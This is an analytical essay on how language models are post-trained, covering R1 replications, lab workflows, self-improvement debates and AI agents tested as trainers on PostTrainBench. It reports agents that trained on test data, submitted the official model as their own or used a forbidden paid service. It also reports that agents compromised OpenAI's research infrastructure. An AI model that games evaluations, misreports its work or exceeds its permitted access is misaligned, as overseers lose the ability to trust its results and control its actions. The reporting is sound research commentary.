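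The details changed, however. The first project had done best with one or two sources, but now four worked better than one. One finding also reversed within the project as the dataset grew. At 10,000 examples, rewriting the task descriptions to make them harder or more varied did not reliably help. At 100,000 examples, the team was running out of distinct tasks, with only 997 in one of its best sources, a forum about the cryptocurrency Tezos. Rewriting those into more than 21,000 variants kept raising scores, whereas repeated attempts at the same tasks had stopped helping. A trainer who had read only about the small experiment would have dropped rewriting, even though the large one depended on it.

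Reinforcement learning brought a similar reversal. SWE-Smith, a collection of synthetic software bugs, was the best of the 95 sources for SFT but came sixth of eight for reinforcement learning, where it added practically nothing. One likely reason is that the starting checkpoint had already been trained on SWE-Smith. The best source for reinforcement learning was a set of short contest problems, each solved by writing a single function, even though the tests involve large programs with many files. Raoof and colleagues think these problems taught the model to stop exploring files aimlessly and get to a solution. All eight runs used identical settings, and their scores spanned 7.6 points, compared with about 2 points of ordinary variation between repeats.

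### Moving to another base model

People who follow a published recipe often want to apply it to a different model, and Lambert writes on Interconnects that changing the model's family is harder than changing its size. In the Tülu project, results carried over extremely well to larger models, with a lower learning rate and sometimes less data. Lambert gives no figures for how much harder it is to move to a new base model, but OLMo 2 shows that people who know the recipe well can do it in as little as a month.

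Part of the difficulty is mundane detail about chat templates. Hugging Face warns that Qwen base models come with a chat template already defined while most Llama base models don't, so the trainer has to set the token that ends a reply to match. The template in DeepSeek's distilled models opens the reasoning section itself, so a checker that expects the model to write the opening tag marks good answers as badly formatted. Warnings like these are easy to write down, and an agent that reads them will avoid these problems.

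More worryingly, a recipe may work because of something peculiar to one base model. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could raise the maths scores of Qwen models even when the rewards had little to do with whether an answer was right, and that other model families did not show the same gains. Those rewards couldn't have taught any maths, so they must have brought out something the Qwen models had already learned. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect when removing the chat template raised a Qwen model's score without any training.

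Most of the evidence from replications comes from projects that started from Qwen models, including DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Hugging Face's models and both OpenThoughts projects. Raoof and colleagues say they never varied the base model, so they can't separate its contribution from that of their data. If Qwen models respond to almost any reasonable training, these replications make incomplete recipes look more sufficient than they are. A team that started from another model family might have got stuck on details that the Qwen teams never needed to know.

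An experienced trainer could presumably tell which parts of a recipe depend on the base model and which would work on any model. Published recipes seldom include this information because finding it out requires repeating the experiments on a second model, which few groups can afford.

### What the delays show

Secret know-how does not seem to have been the main obstacle to repeating R1, because outsiders made progress before DeepSeek disclosed its settings in the expanded paper. Hugging Face matched the distilled models in maths within three weeks, and two groups overtook DeepSeek's 32B result within about two months. The missing details slowed the work, but capable teams recovered them or found substitutes.

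The longer delays have other explanations. None of these groups repeated the full pipeline at full size, and the obvious reason is a lack of compute. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, and Hugging Face was running out of memory at 32 billion. Generating hundreds of thousands of long solutions for the data also takes time, however much the trainer knows. Staffing probably explains much of Olmo 3's ten months. Hugging Face may have left steps unfinished simply because it lost interest once other groups had released what it set out to build.

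Practitioners disagree about which of these matters most. Lambert ranks compute first and people willing to persist with data experiments second. He thinks a company shouldn't try to build a state-of-the-art model above 7 billion parameters with fewer than 500 GPUs. Sathiamoorthy considers good data and training environments the more common bottleneck, especially for ordinary companies, which can rent the rest. He has a commercial interest in this view as chief executive of Bespoke Labs, which sells help with data, but the 17-point and 32-point differences between sources give it some support.

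The two views overlap because finding good data takes experiments, and experiments use compute. Guha and colleagues observe that most researchers can't afford to explore the options and rely instead on intuition, which their results show to be unreliable. Making up for missing know-how therefore mostly means paying for more GPUs, so we can't separate the months of a ten-month delay caused by missing know-how from those caused by missing hardware.

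Once a group with enough GPUs shares this kind of know-how, it is no longer scarce, and its value shows in the work others can skip. Anyone can now download the OpenThoughts data without repeating the thousand experiments behind it, and Lambert's two to four engineers could skip most of the experiments behind Tülu 3.

The replications provide much less evidence about the role of the trainer's intelligence. The people who replicated R1 were both very able and very experienced, so their success is consistent with either account of what a trainer needs. No novice tried it with the same compute, and no experienced team of middling ability documented an attempt.

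## How laboratories change their recipes

By the time outsiders repeat the published version of a recipe, the laboratory that wrote it has usually changed it. Its staff change the recipe all the time and learn much of what they know about training by doing so.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the software to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate the ideas that worked into a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others.

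Post-training teams can repeat this cycle quickly. Lambert writes on Interconnects that pretraining teams get only a few big runs a year, so an improvement has to be ready for one of them, while post-training can improve more or less continuously. In the Interconnects episode on recipes, Timbers describes a researcher who keeps updating both the base model and the reinforcement learning setup and then reruns the training. Timbers says the most complicated part is recording the history and tracing everything.

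Suppose a coding team finds that a small model gains 4 points on coding tests after a day of training on a set of debugging exercises. The team proposes the exercises for the next candidate, the version that might become the release, which also contains changes from five other teams. The new candidate codes better, but it now opens files when a user asks a simple question. Somebody has to find out whether the exercises caused this, alone or together with another team's change, then adjust the data and train again. Lambert says that getting a model exactly right takes many rounds of retraining, even after it has reached the team's first benchmark goals.

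He considers integration the hard part to scale. A company can easily add people who collect data or write evaluations, but not people who make the final decisions about what goes into the model. Some organisations do a lot of good small-scale research and still can't combine it. The number of evaluations makes this harder. Tülu 3 had about ten target evaluations, while frontier laboratories have hundreds, and Lambert says best practices for handling so many are far from established.

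### Small teams and failed runs

Lambert's advice on managing such work draws on Tülu 3 and off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier laboratories. He recommends keeping the core modelling team small as the company grows, preferably in one room, and having people share what they learn so that others can build on it within days. He says a company can split off work that needs no joint design, such as a model's character or its variants for different products. He also advises everyone to expect some training runs to fail and not to overreact.

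He also says that managers can fail by releasing too many models, insisting that every teammate's contribution go into the final model, fixating on a single evaluation, or imposing a technical decision that the experiments don't support. The last is especially harmful because the evidence about what works comes from the models in training, and the people closest to the runs see it first.

This advice somewhat supports the view that experience is scarce. Lambert thinks information silos are in many ways inevitable because the best employees hold so much know-how. But most of his rules would suit any group building one complicated product, and readers can't check the private conversations he draws on. The laboratories he praises also have enormous computing budgets. His most useful comparison is Meta, which he describes as still looking for the right culture despite its talent and resources.

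Lambert says he can't advise a project without spending twenty hours a week in its details, because a one-sentence instruction is of little use without knowing the rest of the recipe, and even a fully documented recipe is hard to modify. This seems to support the same conclusion, but he has some interest in the view, since companies want him for his experience. He would also mostly spend those hours learning facts about the project, such as which runs failed and what went into the data. An agent with access to the logs and code can read those much faster than he can.

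OpenAI has some evidence that agents already do this. Several of its teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests went instead. Colleagues attribute this to the agents, which they say are very good at troubleshooting internal systems. So agents seem to be replacing help that newcomers to a laboratory used to get only from more experienced colleagues.

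### Many teachers, one student

The biggest recent change to the standard recipe had both technical and organisational reasons. For its December 2025 model, V3.2, DeepSeek trained six specialist models, used their answers as SFT data for one general model, and finished with a single reinforcement learning run on mixed tasks. For V4, four months later, it switched to Xiaomi's method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. According to Lambert, OpenAI's latest GPT models also use this method.

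The method works like this:

1. Each team trains a specialist in one area, usually with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.
2. The student, which will become the released model, answers a mixture of questions from all the areas.
3. The training software sends each answer to the specialist for that area. The specialist doesn't write an answer of its own. It reads the student's and calculates the probabilities it would have given to the possible next tokens at each point.
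4. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's, token by token.

The measure of disagreement is the reverse KL divergence. At each position in the answer it is

D = Σᵥ s(v) ln( s(v) / t(v) )

where s(v) is the probability the student gives to token v, t(v) is the probability the specialist gives to it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the two agree completely, D is zero.

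In the problem about the baker who fills 14 boxes with 6 rolls each and has 5 left over, the student might correctly write that 14 × 6 = 84, then give a probability of 0.8 to "so", which would lead to 84 as the answer, and 0.2 to "plus", which would add the leftover rolls. The maths specialist gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Then D = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If training moves the student to 0.3 and 0.7, D falls to about 0.15. RLVR would only have marked the whole attempt wrong, whereas comparison with the specialist's probabilities shows at which word the student went wrong.

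"On-policy" means the student learns from text it wrote itself. SFT on the specialists' solutions would show it good reasoning, but not how to recover from its own mistakes.

The technical reason for this arrangement is that skills conflict in training, which makes data mixtures hard to tune and becomes a growing problem over a long reinforcement learning run on mixed tasks. The organisational reason is that separate teams can work on the specialists in parallel. NVIDIA's earlier Nemotron 3 Super instead went through three rounds of RLVR, then reinforcement learning on software engineering, then a stage based on human preferences. In a sequence like this, a late change to an early stage can disturb every stage after it. Timbers finds the newer arrangement conceptually simpler, and says that a team with a working reinforcement learning system can add it with a few changes.

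However, NVIDIA developed its teachers and student in parallel, which caused a new problem. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra paper, which Lambert reads from in the episode, reports that the method didn't combine teachers well when they came from very different training pipelines. NVIDIA hypothesizes that a student and a teacher trained on different SFT data learn to reason in different ways. The student would then give answers that the teacher is unlikely to produce, making the teacher's probabilities a poor guide. Timbers recalls another paper that recommends starting with an early checkpoint of the teacher, say from step 250, and moving on to later ones as the student catches up.

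NVIDIA also measured how much of each teacher's advantage the student recovered. For example, if a student starts at 50 and ends at 65, and its teacher scores 70, the student has recovered 75%. Lambert and Timbers thought the results showed a significant gap on most tests. But Lambert studied the table for a while and still couldn't fully work out which checkpoint the comparison started from. If someone with his background gets stuck on a detailed public paper, a novice will too, though NVIDIA could clear up this point in a sentence.

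Nobody seems sure how much the method adds. Judging by their developers' descriptions, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 did without it. Timbers doesn't know how much better the on-policy version is, but he thinks Microsoft's choice of ordinary SFT was wise for a new team, because he has often seen recipes collapse when people changed too much at once. He also suspects that laboratories make some changes more because of fashion than because of careful ablations. For example, reinforcement learning from human preferences has gone out of fashion, yet NVIDIA saw large gains from it in Nemotron 3 Super. Even experienced laboratories may therefore not know which parts of their recipes matter.

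### Lossy self-improvement

If agents take over more of this cycle, AI could speed up its own development, which would produce better agents, and so on. The usual name for this is recursive self-improvement. Lambert argued in March 2026, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, that the loop is real but loses too much along the way to cause an explosion. He expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. His argument has three main premises:

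1. Agents can automate research only where success has a narrow measure.
2. Adding more agents in parallel brings diminishing returns.
3. AI systems become more complex as they improve, which makes each further improvement harder.

Lambert supports the premise about narrow measures by saying that the best researchers make many ideas work together, which takes a different skill from raising one score. He says over 90% of the challenge of post-training is in the last 1–3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at everything else. He also compares today's excitement with that around AutoML, the automated search for network designs and settings, which was very popular during his PhD but never changed his job.

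The comparison with AutoML is a little unfair, because those systems searched among options that people had listed, while an agent can read its logs, rewrite the data and change the plan. Agents can also pursue several measures at once, as one did in Chen and colleagues' experiment on misbehaviour, though the experiment included no test of general usefulness. Lambert expects agents to take over configurations and hyperparameters. These settings are a good part of what outsiders had to rediscover when they repeated DeepSeek-R1, so by his own account such know-how won't stay scarce for long.

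Lambert argues that three or four parallel agents help a researcher a lot, but that few people could get more out of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. He adds that agents built on similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and he uses Amdahl's law to illustrate the limit on gains from parallel work. An agent could plan the work for the others, but Lambert expects it to run into the same problem, and better planning wouldn't help much if the agents all had the same idea.

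The premise about complexity comes from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who called it the complexity brake. As evidence, Lambert quotes that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence about language models, since the number of patents also depends on the law and on what inventors bother to patent. The recipes themselves support the premise better, as they went from three steps in InstructGPT to more than ten specialists, each with its own recipe. A reader replied under the essay that models will generate their own training data, almost without limit in mathematics, and that this cancels out the complexity. That may be right where a program can check the answers, but Lambert already concedes those cases.

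Friction can slow exponential growth without making it linear, which is a more serious problem for Lambert's argument. Suppose each generation of models speeds up research by 30%, and the added complexity then takes away 10% of that speed. Research still gets 17% faster each time (1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17), and the gains compound. If complexity takes away 25%, research gets 2.5% slower each time (1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975). Lambert doesn't estimate either number, so his premises support slower growth than some people expect, but not a particular growth curve.

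### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on this. Its September report sorts the agents' work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did increasing amounts of every kind of work between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of what they wrote.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put its agents' success rate at 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The breakdown by type of work is more useful here, and some of it comes from press summaries, including Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026)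 and ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% |

Agents do best at monitoring, where one might expect missing experience to hold them back most, because an engineer's feel for a suspicious curve ought to matter most there. Perhaps most monitoring is routine, such as noticing that a job has crashed, and the summaries don't separate routine checks from subtle ones. The 29% for environments matters more for post-training, because the environment determines what the model gets rewarded for. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds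 that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Other factors could have affected these rates. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warns that a change in their choices may explain part of the rise. In September it used an AI classifier to judge success, but only for tasks whose outcome it could establish. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention.

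The agents' activity has also grown much faster than measured progress. According to ixbt.com, their work rose from half a working day per researcher per day to 5.7 working days, and by mid-October over a tenth of researchers were running at least sixteen agents at once. On an index that combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The research group Epoch AI's own estimate for leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The periods differ, and OpenAI's starts well before most of the growth in agents, so its figure might not yet reflect a recent acceleration.

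OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. This resembles the survey of research managers that Cunningham and colleagues proposed for finding bottlenecks, but theirs would compare a better agent with a worse one, while OpenAI's compares having agents with having none.

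A smaller poll in Infobae compares experience with intelligence more directly. It asked 28 researchers whether they would rather work with the newest internal model or with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, and all but one chose the newest model. But these researchers are experienced themselves and may have had little use for an engineer's experience, so a novice might well choose differently.

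### Google DeepMind's 88 per cent

In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although agents were automating some components. According to ixbt.com's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, and the share of code changes that people delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

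The 88% appears to be the remainder after subtracting the 11.9%. If so, it includes every change in which a person took any part, from rewriting the code to typing one correction, so it doesn't mean that agents got 88% of changes wrong.

The finding of no acceleration is also weaker than it sounds. It draws on a survey of 12 senior staff and an internal index of 92 tests. Before April 2026, the index rose by 0.091 points a month. Afterwards it rose by 0.118 points a month, about 30% faster. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the data are compatible with no acceleration but also with substantial acceleration. DeepMind attributes Argon's above-trend score to more investment and compute.

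Within weeks, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account. He told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out that the interview did not give the size of the effect. Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on self-improvement, wrote that the process speeds up when the post-training team starts asking for an allowance of Argon instead of raw chips. A team that asked for this would be treating the AI's abilities as scarcer than compute.

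All of these people have an interest in the answer. A company that wants customers and investors benefits from describing its AI as a powerful researcher, while a safety report is better received if it finds the danger still low. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed DeepMind's report in *Gemini 4 Argon*, found spin in other parts of it, which changed the older model used for comparison so that Argon always came out ahead. OpenAI's motives are mixed too. It published its September figures on the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). METR, which has no model to sell, wrote in July that many claims of acceleration were credible but that the size of the effect was hard to determine.

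### What people still do

People still do some of the work because someone has to be responsible for it. At DeepMind a person checks every code change before release, and at OpenAI people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Even with better-informed agents, people would still need to make such decisions, because the company wants somebody to answer for them. Lambert similarly doubts that any company will leave billions of dollars of research compute entirely to agents. To the extent that such rules keep people involved, the 88% doesn't measure what agents can't do.

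Know-how plays a smaller part in changing recipes than one might expect. The empty office hours at OpenAI suggest that agents pick up a lot of a laboratory's local know-how once they can read its code and logs. A memory of past failures should still help with diagnosing training problems, which DeepMind lists among the jobs where people remain essential.

That leaves judgement about which ideas to try, how to test them and whether a result is any good. OpenAI's researchers say that agents lack "research taste". The post-training researchers credited people with every core idea they named for both GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Researchers are naturally inclined to credit researchers, but the pretraining staff did not credit people alone for both models. They credited people with all the core ideas for the September model, but some described developing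 ideas for the November model in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

Taste could simply be experience, since someone who has watched a hundred ideas fail may get better at spotting the next failure. If so, veteran researchers should keep a larger lead over agents than new ones do. If taste is mostly general reasoning, everyone's lead should shrink with each new model. The pretraining researchers' answers are weak evidence for general reasoning, though they come from only a few interviews about two releases. One of these researchers told OpenAI that they were still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

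## AI agents that post-train models without a recipe

In PostTrainBench, which Rank and colleagues published in March 2026, an agent has ten hours and one H100 GPU to improve a small base model on one benchmark. It has no recipe and no one to ask for help. It also lacks the code, logs and records of failed runs that an agent inside a laboratory can read.

Pairing four base models (Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B) with seven benchmarks gives 28 separate jobs. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics, and AIME 2025 tests competition mathematics. HumanEval tests writing short Python functions, BFCL tests making correctly formed calls to software functions, and GPQA tests answering graduate-level science questions. The remaining two cover creative writing and medical conversations, and for these another AI model grades the replies.

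The agent may run the evaluation script any number of times, so it can track its score on the test used to grade it. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. A second agent then checks the code, and a run that broke either rule gets the base model's original score.

### How the score works

The seven benchmarks don't count equally. Each benchmark i gets the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (official scoreᵢ − base scoreᵢ)

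and the weights are then scaled to add up to 1. The official score is that of the version the model's own developer post-trained, averaged over the four models. On AIME 2025, the developers' post-training raised the average from 1.7% to 29.2%, a gap of 27.5 points. On function calling it went from 1.5% to 85.0%, a gap of 83.5. A point on AIME therefore counts about three times as much as a point on function calling. This favours the hard benchmarks, where even expert teams gained few points.

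With these weights, closing the whole gap on any one benchmark adds the same 6.2 points to the total. The total is therefore an average of the gap closed, on a scale that runs from 7.5 for the base models to 51.1 for the official ones:

average gap closed = (score − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5)

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in the March paper, 23.2, which closed 36% of the gap. Opus 4.5 scored 17.1 and closed 22%, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 and closed less than 6%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (21.6) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (21.4) came close to Opus 4.6 and cost much less. Model usage for all 28 jobs cost $600 to $750 with Opus 4.6 and under $35 with GPT-5.2. GPU time cost up to another $840 in either case.

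### A few examples do almost as well

Adding plain-text worked examples to the prompt, without any training, more than doubled the base models' score on GSM8K and raised their weighted total to 18.1. That total is higher than what Opus 4.5 achieved with ten hours of training per job.

| Benchmark | Weight | Base model | Base model with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
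| AIME 2025 | 0.23 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA | 0.22 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Medical conversations | 0.18 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 0.11 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | 0.09 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Creative writing | 0.09 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Function calling | 0.07 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Weighted total | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Post-training by Opus 4.6 beat prompting with examples by 5.1 points. The whole lead came from function calling, where the examples hardly helped. On the other tasks, the two methods did about equally well, though Opus 4.6 did worse on HumanEval and GSM8K.

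The GPQA result is also less impressive than it looks. The questions are multiple choice, and random guessing gets 25% of them right. The base models scored 8.5% because they often failed to answer in the expected format, and they scored 25.5% after Opus 4.6 trained them. Training them to pick a random letter every time would have done about as well. This improvement accounts for almost 4 of the 15.7 points the agent gained overall.

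So much of what the agents did was teach the models a format. Rank and colleagues therefore expect going from 7.5 to around 30 to be relatively easy, since simple supervised fine-tuning fixes the format and the internet has plenty of instructions for it. They think reaching 50 and beyond will probably take distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or something new.

### One run in detail

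Format doesn't explain everything, though. Gemma-3-4B solved only 0.5% of the HumanEval problems even with examples in its prompt. Opus 4.5 raised that to 37.3% in 104 turns, despite losing almost six hours to a training job that timed out. Rank and colleagues published a step-by-step account of the run.

The agent began with a seven-item to-do list, checked the time and the GPU, and tested the base model on 20 problems. The model failed all of them. The agent then searched the web for a known collection of synthetic programming exercises and wrote a script to train the model on it with LoRA. The script filtered out any exercise containing one of more than 70 function names from the test, so that the model wouldn't accidentally train on the test questions.

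The job that timed out would have needed almost fifteen hours, but the budget was ten. The agent could have seen this within minutes by checking the progress bar.

After the agent had trained the model on a much smaller dataset, the evaluation program failed to load it. Gemma 3 can also process images, and the program required a configuration file for image processing even though the test contains only text. The agent identified the problem from the error message and downloaded the file from the original model's page.

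The agent fixed the missing file in a few turns because an error message named it. The oversized job used more than half of the budget and produced no error until it was too late. Other agents' runs often have a similar silent fault, in which the trainer mishandles the token that ends a reply. Training runs normally, but the finished model keeps generating text after its answer.

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, examined 100 runs by frontier models on similar jobs and found stopping failures in 23 of them. Another 22 runs used too little training data. When the researchers added written guidance about such mistakes, runs with too little data fell to 3 in 100, but stopping failures only fell to 14. An engineer who had once caused a stopping failure would probably check for it every time.

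### Beating Google at one thing

On a few tasks, the agents beat the companies that developed the models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, where Google's own version scores 67%. On the same task, an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for Hugging Face's version, even though Hugging Face had trained its model to use tools. An agent also beat Google on GPQA, 33% to 31%, though neither score is far above guessing.

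Function calling is well suited to an agent that has ten hours to train a model. The model is given a request such as "How far does a car get in 3 hours at 80 km/h?" and the description of a function, and has to reply with something like distance(speed=80, time=3). The reply is short and either right or wrong, and there are public datasets of similar examples. Google also had to make Gemma good at conversation, reasoning, safety and many languages, and it couldn't sacrifice any of these for a better score on BFCL. The agent's score didn't depend on these other abilities, so the agent could make Gemma worse at all of them without penalty.

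Success was erratic even on function calling, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged only 30.8% over all its runs. Part of the reason must be that runs were disqualified, because the agent trained on the test questions with three of the four base models. The dataset's public page labels these questions as training data, and the agent often failed to notice that they were the test questions.

Epoch AI describes the average over all the jobs as a measure of broad post-training competence. The jobs cover a broad range, but each requires a model to be good at only one thing. The agent therefore never has to find a data mixture that improves one skill without damaging another, and much of a laboratory's experience is in finding such mixtures.

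### Which methods the agents chose

The agents could have used any training method, but nearly all used supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always GRPO after a first stage of SFT, as in DeepSeek-R1. Sonnet 4.6 did this in a third of its jobs and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Sonnet 4.6 scored 16.4 overall, so the more ambitious method didn't obviously help within ten hours. The agents mostly treated the choice of method as settled and worked on the data and settings. Opus 4.6, for example, wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script per job.

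The agents also often left time unused. Sonnet 4.5 usually stopped within two or three hours, and Opus 4.5 gained little after the fifth hour. Rank and colleagues tried offering 20 hours but dropped the experiment because agents often finished in less than ten. More compute wouldn't have helped these agents much, at least with the plans they had.

Some agents broke the rules. The judge flagged 23 runs for training on test material, 12 of them by Opus 4.6, the best performer. One agent submitted the official model after its own attempts had failed, and another generated training data through a paid service even though it had earlier noted that this wasn't allowed. A flagged run scores as if the agent had done nothing, which lowers the agent's average, while undetected cheating raises it.

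### Scores since March

By the time the paper appeared at the 2026 ICML conference, Rank and colleagues had raised the best agent's score to 27.9. In July they released version 1.1 of the benchmark, with stronger protection against cheating. Most of the later scores in this table are official results for that version, as Gao and colleagues list them. The exception is MiniMax M3's 37.1, which LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, already listed in June.

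| Developer | March 2026 paper | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5: 9.9; Opus 4.5: 17.1; Opus 4.6: 23.2 | Opus 4.7: 28.6; Opus 4.8: 33.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 Codex Max: 19.7; GPT-5.2: 21.4; GPT-5.4: 20.2 | GPT-5.5: 27.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 18.1; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 21.6 | |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5: 10.3 | Kimi K3: 32.0 |
| MiniMax | M2.5: 9.5 | M3: 37.1 |

Opus 4.8 closed 60% of the gap. Several agents have passed the 30 points that were supposed to be easy, at least one of them by the harder methods that Rank and colleagues had in mind. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4 in Gao and colleagues' own tests. In 10 of its 28 jobs, it downloaded a larger model and trained the small one on that model's answers, which the rules allow. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this. Training on a larger model's answers helps most in creative writing and medical conversations, where no program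 can check the answers.

Some of these later tests also give the agent more to start with. Gao and colleagues used a scaffold that includes human-written guidance on training, and they pre-downloaded the datasets that other agents had chosen in published runs. Choosing data is a large part of a recipe, so these datasets gave their agents a useful hint.

OpenAI tests its newest models on a smaller version, PostTrainBench Lite, with three base models, four benchmarks and five hours per job. The score is the share of the gap closed between the base model (0) and the official one (1). In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the new models beat GPT-5.5 at selecting training data and at finishing experiments in time. But they "often collapse to a narrow set of strategies" and can't yet reliably design and carry out a full recipe for different models and goals. With more reasoning,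 models sometimes tuned their work too closely to the evaluation and scored worse.

OpenAI gave the same test to GPT-6 Astra in September. The system card puts Astra below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But OpenAI also reports there that Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from its research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. These models seem to be better at finding faults in an existing experiment than at deciding what the experiment should be.

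This also helps to interpret a widely discussed case from July, when GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained the smaller Luna model from a short and rather vague prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol identified the training configurations, selected the GPUs and ran the post-training script. Luna is a far more useful product than anything PostTrainBench has produced, but Sol didn't have to invent the method, because the script already existed, and presumably much of the recipe with it.

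### Agents that build reinforcement learning

Agents do so well with SFT on PostTrainBench that the benchmark is a weak test of whether they could build anything more complicated. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six tasks at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the agent trains a model on a fixed set of problems with a rule for checking answers. At the hardest, the model has to act in an environment while it trains, and the agent has to build the software that collects the model's attempts and trains the model on them.

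The gains varied widely between tasks. ALFWorld is a text game in which the player does household chores, such as washing a mug and putting it in a cupboard. One agent raised the model's success rate on it from 6.0% to 93.3% with a short SFT stage followed by GRPO on the model's own attempts. On DeepSearchQA, which tests research by web search, the gain was 2.75 points, which is within the noise. Reinforcement learning gave the best final result only on ALFWorld, while supervised training did best within the budget on the other five tasks.

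A chore in ALFWorld is either completed or not, and each attempt takes little time and compute, so the agent can quickly see whether its pipeline works. Web research is slower and harder to grade. Success on ALFWorld shows that an agent can build a working reinforcement learning pipeline without a recipe, but mistakes are much harder to recover from in a laboratory's long runs on mixed tasks.

In the same scaffold, changing the model that drove the agent raised the gain on an interactive task from almost nothing to 78 points. The models differed in what they had learned about reinforcement learning as well as in intelligence, so this isn't strong evidence that the trainer's intelligence is the bottleneck.

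### Cleverer, better read or better equipped

The same doubt applies to the rise on PostTrainBench from Sonnet 4.5's 9.9 to Opus 4.8's 33.8. If intelligence were the limit, one would expect scores to climb steadily with each release. Comparisons within one scaffold also fit that explanation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1, while Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored only 7.4, with many runs that ended early and left no usable model.

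OpenAI's models fit this pattern less well. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored between 19.7 and 21.4, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 each, so there was no measurable progress until GPT-5.5. More reasoning by the same model didn't reliably help either. GPT-5.3 Codex went from 13.8 to 17.8 when it reasoned more, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max went from 19.7 to 17.2. That drop could be noise, but Rank and colleagues suspect that the extra text filled the model's context window, so it had to summarise its work more often and lost details.

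Changing the scaffold can affect an agent's score more than switching to a new model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 in OpenAI's Codex CLI but only 7.7 in OpenCode, an open-source alternative, and 7.7 is about what the base models score without training. Gemini 3 Pro scored 3 points lower in OpenCode, while Opus 4.5 did equally well in both scaffolds. The OpenCode scores come from single runs, but the 12-point difference for GPT-5.1 Codex Max is larger than the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 likewise rose from 20.2 in March to 26.2 in Gao and colleagues' tests, where it had the written guidance and the ready-made datasets. Developers improve their scaffolds along with their models, so better scaffolds probably account for some of the rise in scores between generations.

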